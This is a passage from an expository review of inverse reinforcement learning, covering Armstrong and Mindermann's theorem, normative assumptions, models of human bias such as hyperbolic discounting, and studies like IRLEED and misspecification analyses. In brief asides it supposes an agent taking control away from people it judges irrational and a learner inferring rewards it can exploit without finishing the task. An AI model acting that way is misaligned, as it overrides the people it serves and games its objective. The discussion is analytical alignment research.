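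For the walker who takes ten minutes to reach the station, the table would list which way the walker turns at every corner, in all weathers and after every possible experience. It might show that the walker would switch to the seven-minute route after seeing a map. But it would record only the switch, not the reason for it. The walker might have realised that the long route was a mistake, as most people would conclude, or might have wanted to please whoever produced the map.

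Machine learning normally improves a model by making its predictions more accurate, but a perfectly accurate model of the walker predicts a ten-minute walk, and an agent that acts on this prediction will also take ten minutes. To do better, the agent has to discard part of the walker's behaviour, and the error model specifies which part. Christiano therefore wrote that the error model "isn't an afterthought – it's the main affair".

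Researchers can't use predictive accuracy to choose the error model either. In the noisily rational model, the probability of choosing A over B depends only on the product βd, where d is the amount by which A's reward exceeds B's. The 73.1% in the earlier example came from β = 1 and d = 1, but β = −1 and d = −1 give the same figure and describe a person who prefers B but tends to pick the worse option. The two accounts therefore fit every possible set of choices equally well. Yet an agent that maximises the first reward always chooses A, while one that maximises the second always chooses B. Researchers normally rule out the second account by requiring β to be positive, an assumption about people that can't be inferred from their choices.

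Christiano also doubted that a more principled definition of the aim would help. Evolution shaped the brain, so the brain most likely optimises something like reproductive success. An agent that accepted this answer would treat contraception as a mistake. A learner can therefore also go wrong by treating things people value as mistakes and "correcting" them.

### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave the problem a mathematical form. They describe a person by a reward function R and a *planner* p, which is the process, biases included, that turns the reward into behaviour. The person's policy is then

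π = p(R).

A planner p and a reward R are *compatible* with the policy π if together they produce it. The learner is given π exactly and has to infer p and R.

Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. This is true because one possible planner produces π whatever reward it receives.

Every reward function therefore remains possible. This ambiguity is harder to reduce than the one Ng and Russell described, which demonstrations in enough different environments can reduce if the demonstrator behaves optimally. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so more demonstrations would add no information.

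The table applies this to the walker. It lists the wrong turn, the liking for the longer street, three explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate, and a reversed version of the wrong turn.

| Explanation | Planner | Reward | What an agent maximising the reward does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong turn | Tries to collect reward but makes an error | −1 per minute | Takes the seven-minute route |
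| Liking for the street | Makes no errors | −1 per minute, plus 5 for the longer street | Takes the ten-minute route |
| Indifferent planner | Takes the ten-minute route whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything at all |
| Greedy planner | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the walker would do, 0 for anything else | Copies the walker |
| Anti-greedy planner | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the walker would do, 0 for anything else | Anything except what the walker would do |
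| Reversed wrong turn | Tries to avoid reward but makes an error | 1 per minute | Stays away from the station as long as possible |

All six explanations predict the same walk. The indifferent planner is a fixed routine with no aim. Under the greedy planner, the walker is perfect by definition, so an agent that accepts this explanation can only mimic the walker.

#### The regret bound

Armstrong and Mindermann also show how much an agent could lose, using a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017. If Reg(π, R) is the regret of policy π under reward R, then for any policy π that the agent might follow,

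max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

For some reward function, the agent's regret is at least half the largest possible regret, M. Let R′ be a reward function under which the best policy earns M more than the worst. If the agent's policy earns at least M/2 less than the best policy under R′, the bound holds. Otherwise, it earns more than M/2 above the worst. Reversing the sign of R′ makes the worst policy the best, so the agent's policy then earns more than M/2 less than the best.

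For example, suppose one of two actions has a reward of 1 and the other −1, and the agent doesn't know which is which. If it picks the wrong one, its regret is 2. The agent can limit its expected regret to 1 by tossing a coin, but it can't guarantee anything better.

The bound also applies to an agent that copies people, so imitation too depends on the assumption that people do reasonably well by their own standards. But the bound describes how each agent does under the reward function that is worst for it, and the theorem gives no reason to think that real people have that reward function.

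### Why a preference for simplicity does not settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle doesn't rule out the indifferent and anti-greedy planners, even though they look contrived.

They measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Their argument has three steps:

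1. Take the simplest planner and reward that are compatible with the person's policy. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy, so a program for the two becomes a program for the policy with one short extra instruction.
2. Another short instruction turns the policy into a degenerate explanation, such as "follow this policy and ignore the reward".
3. Each degenerate explanation is therefore at most c bits longer than the simplest explanation, where c is the length of the extra instructions.

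If the simplest explanation takes a million bits and c is 100, the indifferent planner with its zero reward takes at most 1,000,100 bits. The reversed explanation needs only a short extra instruction to put a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward, so a person's aims and their exact opposite have nearly the same complexity.

#### Programming languages and other measures

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct explanation of human behaviour and every other explanation needs an enormous program. Choosing the simplest explanation would then give the correct one, but only because the designer had built it into the language. Complexities in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict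 their result to "reasonable" languages, in which c is small, and acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

They also consider other measures of complexity. Counting running time does not penalise the indifferent planner, which takes no longer to run than the policy itself. It seems to penalise the greedy planner, which has to check each available action against what the person would do, but they sketch a shortcut for it and the third planner. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent planner, whose reward is zero, while limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy one. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three, but a learner could still combine them, for instance by treating the walker as indifferent on some streets and greedy on others.

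#### The unproved step

The argument implies that the degenerate explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest one. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that they are also simpler than the explanation people would consider reasonable, citing evidence that human irrationality is complicated. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable explanation would have to specify how strong this effect is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what is rational. Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people changed their minds about a well-known choice between gambles after researchers argued with them.

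This evidence shows that a reasonable explanation is complicated, but so is human behaviour. The shortest program that reproduces a person's behaviour might contain something like the person's aims and biases. The degenerate explanations would then be slightly longer than the reasonable one, because they would need that program plus an extra instruction. Even a small difference matters because, under the standard simplicity rule, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so ten extra bits make it 1,024 times less likely.

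The machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) published referees' reports on a draft of the paper. One referee objected that the constants could be large. The number of explanations grows exponentially with such a constant, so being "among the simplest" might mean little. The referee also questioned the assumption that a reasonable explanation needs much more information than the policy, but accepted it after the authors replied. Another referee complained that the paper made strong claims about people without any human data.

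A comparison with physics gives a reason to doubt the conjecture. Any history of the universe fits an empty starting state plus a "law" that lists everything that happens, yet physicists still find a preference for simple laws useful. However, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that when two physical theories make identical predictions, it makes no practical difference which one we use. Two explanations of a person can also make identical predictions, but an agent will act on the reward in one of them, so the choice may determine whether it helps or harms.

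The first theorem is therefore secure, while the claim that simplicity favours the wrong explanation is plausible but unproved.

### What the theorem leaves open

According to the theorem, no method can identify people's mistakes from their behaviour without assuming something about how they pursue their aims, however much data or computing power it has. The theorem leaves open the possibility that a learner could outperform its demonstrators if it starts with a *normative assumption*, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as a belief about people's aims or rationality that observation can't supply.

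All the successful methods described earlier relied on an assumption of this kind, so their results are compatible with the theorem.

A learner can rule out many explanations with the modest assumption that people get more of what they want than they would by acting at random. For the walker, this excludes the indifferent planner, the anti-greedy planner and the reversed wrong turn. The remaining explanations would lead an agent to take either the seven-minute route or the ten-minute one, so at worst it would repeat the walk. But the assumption is false for the earlier person with a consistent bias, who did worse than chance.

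Mistakes can be useful evidence once a learner has the right planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* proves that a person whose average error shrinks to zero may reveal only the best action in each state. A noisily rational person's mistakes also show how much worse the other actions are. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) similarly found in *Human irrationality* that an irrational person can reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one, if the learner models the irrationality correctly.

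Mistakes are easier to identify in narrow tasks. The wobbles in a helicopter pilot's loops, for example, are clearly unintentional. Christiano accepted that a simple error model can work where people behave roughly rationally, such as when driving from one place to another. But he expected the approach to fail for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies, where the consequences reach far beyond a single task and people disagree about what counts as a mistake.

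### Assumptions that people share

People routinely recognise each other's mistakes and often agree about them. For example, hardly anyone thinks Lee Sedol wanted to lose at Go. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this. They conclude that people must share normative assumptions, because the theorem also applies to human observers. If so, designers could try to build the same assumptions into a machine.

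Researchers disagree about what these assumptions are. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong argues that a person's preferences are an interpretation rather than a fact about the world. People interpret each other in similar ways because they have similar brains and use their own feelings to understand other people's. A machine without this capacity could predict human behaviour perfectly and conclude, without being wrong, that humans are fully rational.

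A commenter called Veedrac replied that people are physical beings and not arbitrary programs. Veedrac prefers a happy life to one of pure agony, and anyone who denied this would be factually mistaken. A preference isn't subjective just because many mathematical models can describe it. We could measure temperature on a scale where hotter objects have lower numbers, but which of two objects was hotter would still be a fact.

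To tell which actions are mistakes, a learner needs assumptions as well as a record of people's choices. If facts about experiences such as pain and pleasure determine what people want, scientists might discover these assumptions by studying minds. If not, designers have to choose the assumptions or copy the human capacity for empathy into the machine.

A more radical criticism is that people may not have a fixed reward for a learner to find. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) treats rationality as a social norm that people learn, and preferences as a product of experience and social life. It criticises IRL for assuming that preferences stay the same, when someone may prefer rock music at one time and electronic music later. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) challenges the wider practice of modelling people as approximate maximisers of anything.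 If these criticisms are right, a learner might still pick up a community's standards for what counts as a mistake, but those standards could differ between communities and change over time.

### Evidence from speech and from inside the mind

People also talk about their mistakes. The walker might arrive at the station and say, "I took a wrong turn." If walkers who took a wrong turn admit it half the time, and walkers who like the street falsely claim a wrong turn 1% of the time, the remark is 50 times as likely after a wrong turn. A single long walk made a liking for the street about 19 times as likely as a wrong turn, so the walk and the remark together make a wrong turn between two and three times as likely as a liking for the street.

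But speech is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it. To work out how often walkers tell the truth, the learner would have to know which of them really took a wrong turn. In *Future directions for ambitious value learning*, the AI researcher Rohin Shah suggests assumptions that could fill this gap, for example that regret is bad, or that people lie about their values in much the same way as they lie about facts. A learner could also assume that people's words and actions should mostly reflect the same aims. It would need a similar assumption to interpret corrections, since a person who stops an agent may be mistaken.

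The process that produces the behaviour can also provide evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who calls Bob's bet with a very strong hand. Only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob win, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice may want the money and have calculated from the cards that Bob will probably lose. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the winning cards. The two rewards are exact opposites here, but both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could check whether the code estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's behaviour.

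In *Normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong turns this into a general method. A short program searches an agent's code for a part that assigns numbers to outcomes and another part that uses those numbers to choose actions. If it finds both, it returns the first part as the agent's reward. The program can be much simpler than the reward it finds, so designers may not have to write down human values in full. But it only works on code with this structure, and it would find nothing in a human brain. Even with Alice, the observer has to assume that the labels in the code mean what they appear to mean.

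Armstrong later proposed a version for people. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), people would supply the assumptions and definitions, and the AI would do most of the inference. The AI would work from *partial preferences*, which *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's “Research Agenda v0.9”* describes as simple judgments that one thing is better than another, each tied to the mental model the person was using at the time. It would then combine them, starting with preferences about how to handle other preferences.

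The choice of assumption matters more when an agent can influence people. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of manipulative advertising. If an agent treats every purchase as rational, it will conclude that people really like whatever its advertisements persuade them to buy. An agent that keeps people's original reward and attributes the purchase to the planner can recognise that the advertisement left them worse off. However, the same reasoning could lead an agent to take control away from people whenever it judged them irrational, because doing so would increase their reward as the agent understands it.

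### Assumptions from language models

Language models learn from text in which people explain and judge one another, so they might supply the assumptions that people share. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested this in two ways. First, they gave models 47 decisions in which someone chose one group of sweets over others, and had them rank the choices by how strongly each showed a liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking, or 0.87 when electric shocks replaced the sweets.

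In the second test, models predicted people's choices between gambles in 9,831 problems. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at 0.94 with always choosing the gamble with the highest average payout, but people's actual choices correlated with that strategy at only 0.48. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the actual choices at 0.61.

The two results are consistent because people also overestimate how rational others are. The models Liu and colleagues tested seem to have learned the same assumption. A language model may therefore be a good source of the judgments people would make about each other, but people sometimes mistake each other's errors for preferences. The tests used models from 2024, and newer ones may predict people's choices better.

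Other researchers represent a person's intentions as programs. *GRACE* (2025) describes a language model that writes and improves reward functions as computer code. In BabyAI, a set of simple simulated tasks, it recovered the true reward with high accuracy from good and bad demonstrations, but it struggled when situations were described by long lists of numbers. Labelling a demonstration "bad" is itself a normative assumption. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers a robot demonstrator's intentions as programs, using a planner with limited ability to choose steps and carry out movements. Here the normative assumption comes from the designers' choice of planner.

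A designer could try to make people behave more like the error model instead of improving the model. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested whether this is possible for the way people express preferences when they train an AI system.

### Learning from people whose aims are known

A learner can also get its assumptions from examples of behaviour whose aim is already known. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) train a neural network on many tasks. For each task, the network receives examples of behaviour and the true reward of various states, and it learns to predict the rewards from the behaviour without needing a theory of how people make mistakes.

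This can correct even a consistent bias. Suppose the training examples show that people of a certain kind choose the better of two actions only 26.9% of the time. When a new person of this kind chooses B over A, the learner can infer that A is probably better. After observing enough choices, it will always pick A, whereas standard IRL would always pick B.

Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with unlimited training data and a suitable network, the agent's expected return approaches the highest possible given the behaviour it sees. The proof assumes that new behaviour comes from the same distribution as the training examples, so people must make the same kinds of mistakes, equally often, when pursuing the same aims.

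They tested the method on a simulated robot arm, with 1,280 training tasks and 100 demonstrations of each. The score was 1 if the arm, or the object it was moving, ended at the goal, and 0 if it ended no closer than it began. In one test, the demonstrator only reached towards the object's goal and never picked the object up. The agent still learned to move the object and scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for an agent trained on the true reward. Behavioural cloning, GAIL and a related method scored 0 or less. In another test, the demonstrator circled the wrong position.

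| Task, with the demonstrator circling the wrong position | 80 tasks, 100 labelled states each | 1,280 tasks, 10,000 labelled states each | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a position | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Moving an object | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

The demonstrations were deliberately poor, and the agents did far better than their demonstrators. But when the labelled states did not cover everywhere the agent might go, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the agent could exploit without completing the task.

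These demonstrators were programs, and the simulator supplied the true rewards. With people, researchers can set the goal in a game or a paid experiment and see how players fall short of it. They can't do the same for someone choosing a career or raising a child. Researchers who trained a learner on that data would have to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes in the rest of their lives, and they could not use the same data to test that assumption.

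## Can human error be modelled well enough?

Researchers can model human error well enough to improve on human performance in some narrow tasks, particularly when they already know what people were trying to do. Modelling error is much harder when the aim is unknown. Even a small flaw in the error model can then lead researchers to infer a badly wrong reward, and a model that predicts behaviour more accurately may describe the person's aims less accurately.

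### Biases written in by hand

The most direct approach is to write a known bias into the error model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) did this for false beliefs and *time inconsistency*, the tendency to make plans and later abandon them.

*Hyperbolic discounting* is one model of time inconsistency, in which a reward d days away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. With k = 1, $100 today counts as 100 and $110 tomorrow as 55, so a person takes the $100. If the $100 is 30 days away and the $110 is 31 days away, they count as about 3.2 and 3.4, so the same person prefers to wait for the $110. When the 30th day comes, they change their mind and take the $100. Standard IRL assumes that people discount by the same factor γ for each day of delay, which never produces this reversal.

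In Evans and colleagues' main example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian café but goes into a doughnut shop on the way. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to her and the café meal 10, the shop is three steps away and the café five, and k = 1 per step. At the start, the doughnut counts as 6/4 = 1.5 and the meal as 10/6 = 1.67, so she heads for the café. At the shop door, the doughnut counts as 6 and the meal as 10/3 = 3.3, so she goes in. Evans and colleagues call a planner like Alice *naive*, because she doesn't foresee that her preference will change. A *sophisticated* planner would foresee it and might take a longer route to avoid the shop.

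Their learner models many possible people, each with different tastes, beliefs, discounting and noise, and calculates how likely each would be to take the observed path. In one test, the data showed someone choosing doughnuts twice and the café once. The learner calculated a 0.59 probability that the person preferred the café. A learner without time inconsistency inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the café visit as noise. Of 50 people who saw the same three trips, 54% thought the person preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this only weakly supports the learner's answer.

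People's explanations of single trips were more informative. When 120 people knew that the walker had gone to the café before, they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation for the odd routes. Another 71 people, who saw a trip without this background and wrote their own explanations, more often suggested a simple preference or a false belief, such as not knowing that a noodle shop had closed. The learner's three most probable explanations were the same as theirs.

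In this approach, researchers define mistakes using a list of biases, then check the list by seeing whether other people agree. Evans and colleagues had good reason to want a better standard than human judgment, since people tend to overestimate how rational others are.

### Procrastination and long-term plans

Steinhardt and Evans use procrastination to show what can go wrong when the model leaves out a bias. In their example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. The work has a reward of −1, and completing it brings a later reward R, minus a tiny amount for each day of delay. She does it on the last possible day. The learner is given the −1 and has to infer R.

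A fully rational person would do the task on the first day or never, because waiting brings no benefit. In the standard model, where Alice is rational apart from random noise, each day of waiting is therefore evidence that R is small. After six days, the model assigns a very high probability to R being less than 1, meaning that Alice doesn't care about the task. When she finally does the work, noise accounts for the whole record in this model, and the estimate of R ends up only slightly above where it started. A model that also allows for hyperbolic discounting never assigns a high probability to her not caring.

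Someone who cares about a task might still keep putting it off. Suppose that the reward is R = 2.5, the discount rate is k = 1, and the reward arrives the day after the work. Ignoring the tiny penalty for delay, working today has a value of −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25, while working tomorrow has a value of −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. Working tomorrow therefore looks better every day until the last, when the only options are working, with a value of 0.25, and not doing the task, with a value of 0.

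An agent with the better model could outperform Alice by starting the paper on the first day, whereas one with the standard model might cancel the paper on the sixth. However, when the better model's designers tell the agent to maximise R without Alice's discounting, they are making their own judgment that procrastination is a mistake, which the model doesn't prove.

#### Why better prediction can favour the wrong aim

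Steinhardt and Evans also describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of their actions. A model with the right goal could predict all of them, but if it has a few details wrong and mispredicts two days, its accuracy falls to 98%. A learner that selects the more accurate model will then infer the wrong goal, and an agent that acts on that goal will look for more boring tasks for the person to do.

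Predictive accuracy gives every day equal weight, even though day 100 is far more informative about the aim than any other. Steinhardt and Evans suggest that a learner could concentrate on predictions closely tied to the reward, but it would need some idea of which predictions those are.

Steinhardt and Evans accept that the detail in real behaviour could help the correct model. For example, a student preparing for an exam will study the topics likely to come up, which someone reading for pleasure has no reason to do. But they note that less realistic models have sometimes predicted better. For years, language models that treated a sentence as a simple chain of words outperformed models based on its grammatical structure.

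The available data make the problem worse. Internet companies mostly have short records of many people, and even their long records leave out what happens offline. A log might show a student reading course notes for weeks but not the exam or the internship that followed, so the equivalent of day 100 is missing.

Hand-written models also have to anticipate each kind of error. Steinhardt and Evans mention a person who keeps forgetting passwords and has to reset them. A learner whose model doesn't account for this kind of forgetting might conclude that the person likes resetting passwords.

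### Inferring mistaken beliefs

People may also act sensibly on a wrong idea of how a system responds. A driver who skids on ice may have steered correctly for a dry road. In 2018, Reddy, Dragan and Levine, in *Where Do You Think You’re Going?*, presented a way to infer such beliefs and use them to help. It works as follows:

1. Watch a person attempt several tasks whose goals are known.
2. Find the beliefs about the system under which the person's actions would have been nearly the best available.
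3. When the person acts again, work out what they expected to happen and carry out whichever action really has that effect.

Step 2 needs several tasks with different goals. If the learner only saw someone trying to land a craft at one site, it could explain every action by supposing that the person thought all controls led there. Reddy and colleagues also tested assuming that the person only expects results that some available action could really produce.

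They tried the method with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, where the craft must land between two flags. The flags could be in nine places, giving nine tasks with known goals. The algorithm inferred that people played as if the game ran more slowly than it did. With the algorithm's help, the players succeeded significantly more often and crashed significantly less often, and the craft's average speed fell by 30%. The table gives the number of actions per minute and the players' average ratings of some statements, from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

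| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Actions per minute | 18 | 84 |
| "I didn't crash" | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| "I landed between the flags" | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| "I intuitively understood the physics of the game" | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| "My intended actions were carried out" | 2.75 | 5.25 |

The person and the machine together did better than the person alone, even though the machine had no reward function for the game while it was helping. The known goals and the game's real physics determined what counted as a mistake. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may instead understand a system perfectly well but lack the mental capacity to plan with that knowledge. The help could work in either case, so its success doesn't show that the players' beliefs were wrong.

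In a simulation, the team also used the inferred beliefs for IRL. The demonstrator was a program with wrong beliefs about how its actions moved it around a grid. Standard maximum-entropy IRL failed to learn its reward, but the same method recovered the reward accurately when it first learned the beliefs from tasks with known goals. Learning the beliefs and the reward together worked better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach. The impossibility theorem applies to learning both from the same behaviour, and the two-stage approach avoids it by starting with known goals.

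The method has been tested only with simple beliefs. For tasks with continuous movement, the model of a person's beliefs had at most seven parameters and did not allow those beliefs to change. Someone's beliefs about a career or a marriage would be much harder to describe this way.

### Learning the biases from data

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the whole planner instead of specifying its biases. Schwarzer and colleagues describe two versions of this approach. The first trains a neural network on pairs of rewards and policies to predict how people with a given reward behave. It then searches for the reward that would make the network reproduce a new person's policy. The second doesn't need the person's rewards to be known, but it relies on demonstrators who are nearly optimal. The first version therefore defines mistakes relative to a known reward, and the second defines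 them relative to near-optimal behaviour.

Shah and colleagues found that learning the planner could work better than assuming the wrong bias, but their method needed an approximate neural-network planner, and the approximation hurt performance more than learning the planner helped. The version with known rewards also needed the person's complete policy, which is rarely available.

*Supervised Reward Inference*, described earlier, avoids these difficulties because it predicts the reward directly from behaviour. It can learn from almost any kind of behaviour, including gestures that are meant to communicate a goal without achieving it. The reward labels in the training data determine what counts as a mistake.

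If the behaviour is ambiguous, the method averages the possible rewards. Suppose that, among people who behaved in a certain way, the reward for action A was 1 higher than for action B for 70% of them, and 1 lower for the rest. A's average reward is 0.4 higher. An agent that always chooses A for such people will be wrong 30% of the time, but it can't get a higher expected return from the same evidence.

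Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that when nobody can calculate the true reward, people could label the goals or rewards, or a computer could estimate them from speech or facial expressions. This would extend the method beyond simulations, but the labels could also be wrong. If the labellers share the demonstrators' bias, the network will learn the bias as if it were a goal.

#### Comparing demonstrators with one another

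Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, use no labels. Their method, IRLEED, assumes that all the demonstrators share a true reward r but that each misjudges it in a different way. Demonstrator i acts on the reward

rᵢ = r + εᵢ,

where εᵢ is that person's bias, and makes noisily rational choices with precision βᵢ. The method estimates r, the biases and the precisions together. It penalises large biases, because otherwise it could set the shared reward to zero and explain everything as individual bias.

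The method treats a mistake as a departure from what the demonstrators have in common. Suppose the true reward for A is 1 higher than for B, and five equally precise people behave as if the difference were 3, 2, 1, 0 and −1. If the method penalises the squares of the biases, the best shared estimate is the average, 1, which is correct. But if all five prefer B because it is familiar, the average will be negative and the method will treat their bias as the true reward.

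More data doesn't solve this problem, because the predicted behaviour stays the same if we add an amount to the shared reward and subtract it from everyone's bias. The true reward is one of the solutions that fit best, but Beliaev and Pedarsani can't guarantee that the method will find it.

IRLEED was tested on two simulated control tasks, each with three flawed programs as demonstrators. The table compares it with inverse soft-Q learning, the standard method it builds on. A score of 1 means the agent matched the best demonstrator's return.

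| Demonstrators | Cartpole, standard | Cartpole, IRLEED | Lunar lander, standard | Lunar lander, IRLEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy and biased | 0.97 | 1.55 | 0.68 | 1.28 |
| Noisy only | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.14 |
| Biased only | 1.03 | 1.09 | 0.94 | 1.30 |
| Neither | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

IRLEED outperformed the best demonstrator in five of the six cases with flawed demonstrators and tied in the other. In a separate grid task, it scored on average 30.3% higher than maximum-entropy IRL across 121 combinations of noise and bias. The grid task suits the method because the demonstrators' biases came from a distribution centred on zero, so they tended to cancel out.

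The results with people are less convincing. Beliaev and Pedarsani used recordings of skilled people playing two Atari games. When IRLEED learned from these recordings alone, it scored 123 on Space Invaders and 1,087 on Q*bert, compared with 768 and 8,049 when it learned from an expert program. Beliaev and Pedarsani attribute the low scores to differences in colour and timing between the recordings and the simulator. When it learned from both sources, IRLEED scored 910 and 9,336, while the standard method scored 755 and 8,182. This shows that IRLEED can make better use of mixed data than the standard method, but not that it can identify human biases.

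### Which errors in the model matter

No error model will describe people perfectly, so we need to know which flaws are harmless. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answered this for the standard models. They consider a learner with unlimited data that assumes one model of behaviour while the person follows another. The inferred reward is usable if it has the same best policies as the true reward. A stricter standard also requires it to rank all the other policies correctly.

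The table gives their results for a learner that assumes people are noisily rational. "May be wrong" means that correct data can, but won't always, lead to a wrong answer.

| Flaw in the model | Best policies | Ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| The person is more or less random than the learner assumes | Correct | Correct |
| The person takes the best actions most often in every state, but the probabilities don't follow the formula | Correct | May be wrong |
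| In some state, the person takes a worse action more often than the best one | May be wrong | May be wrong |
| The learner has the wrong discount factor | May be wrong | May be wrong |
| The learner has the wrong transition probabilities | May be wrong | May be wrong |

The noisily rational model can therefore work despite many kinds of error, as long as the best action is always the most common one. This matches the earlier two-action example, where the learner succeeded with the noisy person and failed with the biased one. Alice's procrastination violates this condition because she waits on the first day, when the best action is to work.

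An incorrect ranking may not matter until circumstances change. Suppose a walker takes the seven-minute route to the station 60% of the time, a ten-minute route 15% of the time and a two-hour detour 25% of the time. The learner correctly infers that the seven-minute route is best but ranks the detour above the ten-minute route. If the city then closes the seven-minute route, an agent that maximises the inferred reward will take the detour.

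Other models are less robust to error. A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour can't tolerate any departure from that assumption. One that uses maximum causal entropy, a version of the maximum-entropy model, can still rank all policies correctly if it misjudges how much weight the person gives to randomness, but not if it makes any other error.

The result about discount factors surprised Skalse and Abate, because researchers often choose the factor fairly arbitrarily. The earlier bridge example shows why the choice matters. Suppose the learner assumes a discount factor of 0.9 and infers a reward with a bonus of 2.7 for stepping onto a bridge and a penalty of 3 for leaving it one step later. The discounted penalty is 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, which cancels the bonus, so the two have no effect on the behaviour the learner expects. If the correct factor is 0.5, the discounted penalty is only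 1.5, so an agent that plans with this factor gains 1.2 from every crossing and may go out of its way to cross bridges.

#### Small errors

These theorems require the best policies, or the ranking of policies, to be exactly right, so they don't show whether a small flaw causes a small error or a large one. To address this, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, used a measure of distance between rewards. The measure removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies, such as the cancelling bonus and penalty, and puts both rewards on the same scale. The distance is 0 when the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in reverse. Skalse and Abate concluded that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors.

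If a person choosing between actions A and B picks A 50.1% of the time, the learner infers that A is slightly better, but at 49.9% it infers that B is slightly better. A change of 0.2 percentage points in behaviour moves the inferred reward from one extreme of the scale to the other. This may not matter if the person really is almost indifferent, but it could be serious if the choice is important and the person makes it almost at random.

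Other kinds of misspecification can be just as harmful. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues showing that mistaking which options a person had can be catastrophic for the inference. Schwarzer and colleagues cite a proof that, in tasks with a continuous range of actions, arbitrarily small errors in the model can lead to almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

Prior knowledge of the reward can make a learner less sensitive to wrong assumptions. For example, if only one event carries any reward, the discount factor doesn't affect which policies are best, so getting it wrong may do no harm. This is one reason error models are more likely to work for landing a spacecraft than for planning a life.

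### What mistakes can reveal

The example of Alice and the café shows how a learner with the right error model can learn more from a mistake than from a good decision. Her decision to set out shows that the meal is worth more than 1.5 doughnuts to her, and her change of mind at the shop shows that it is worth less than 3. Someone who didn't discount and walked straight to the café would show only that the meal was worth more than one doughnut.

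*Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (Giles and Chan, 2020) tested a similar idea with simulated people who were still learning how their environment worked. In the simplest example, one action produces an apple and another a banana, but the results are sometimes swapped. If they are swapped half the time, an experienced person knows that the choice makes no difference, so their choice doesn't reveal which fruit they prefer. A beginner tends to repeat an action that produced the preferred fruit and abandon one that didn't. This shows an observer which fruit the beginner prefers, even though it doesn't help the beginner get it.

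Giles and Chan then designed a small task in which an experienced demonstrator would behave the same way under any of four rewards. After 500 demonstrations, the learner had learned nothing about the experienced demonstrator's reward, but it had identified a fairly precise beginner's reward almost with certainty. In a five-by-five grid with 25 possible rewards, however, beginners revealed more than experienced demonstrators when the demonstrators' choices were noisy, but less when the choices were precise.

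The benefit depended on using the right kind of model. When the learner modelled beginners as experienced or experienced demonstrators as beginners, it gave the true reward a probability only slightly above the 4% expected from guessing, even after 181 demonstrations. But when it correctly modelled the demonstrator as someone still learning and had only the details of the learning process wrong, it still did well in most cases. This is encouraging for designers, who are more likely to know that someone is a beginner than exactly how that person learns.

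Difficult decisions can also be informative. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no decisions in which a person must balance two kinds of error, such as treating a healthy patient and failing to treat a sick one. If every patient is almost certainly healthy or almost certainly sick, most doctors will make the same decisions. A doctor who treats a patient with a 30% chance of illness shows that they consider a missed illness at least 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The paper proves that more uncertain decisions make such preferences easier to identify, and that a learner can sometimes identify them exactly even when the person's decisions aren't optimal.

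### What economists can identify

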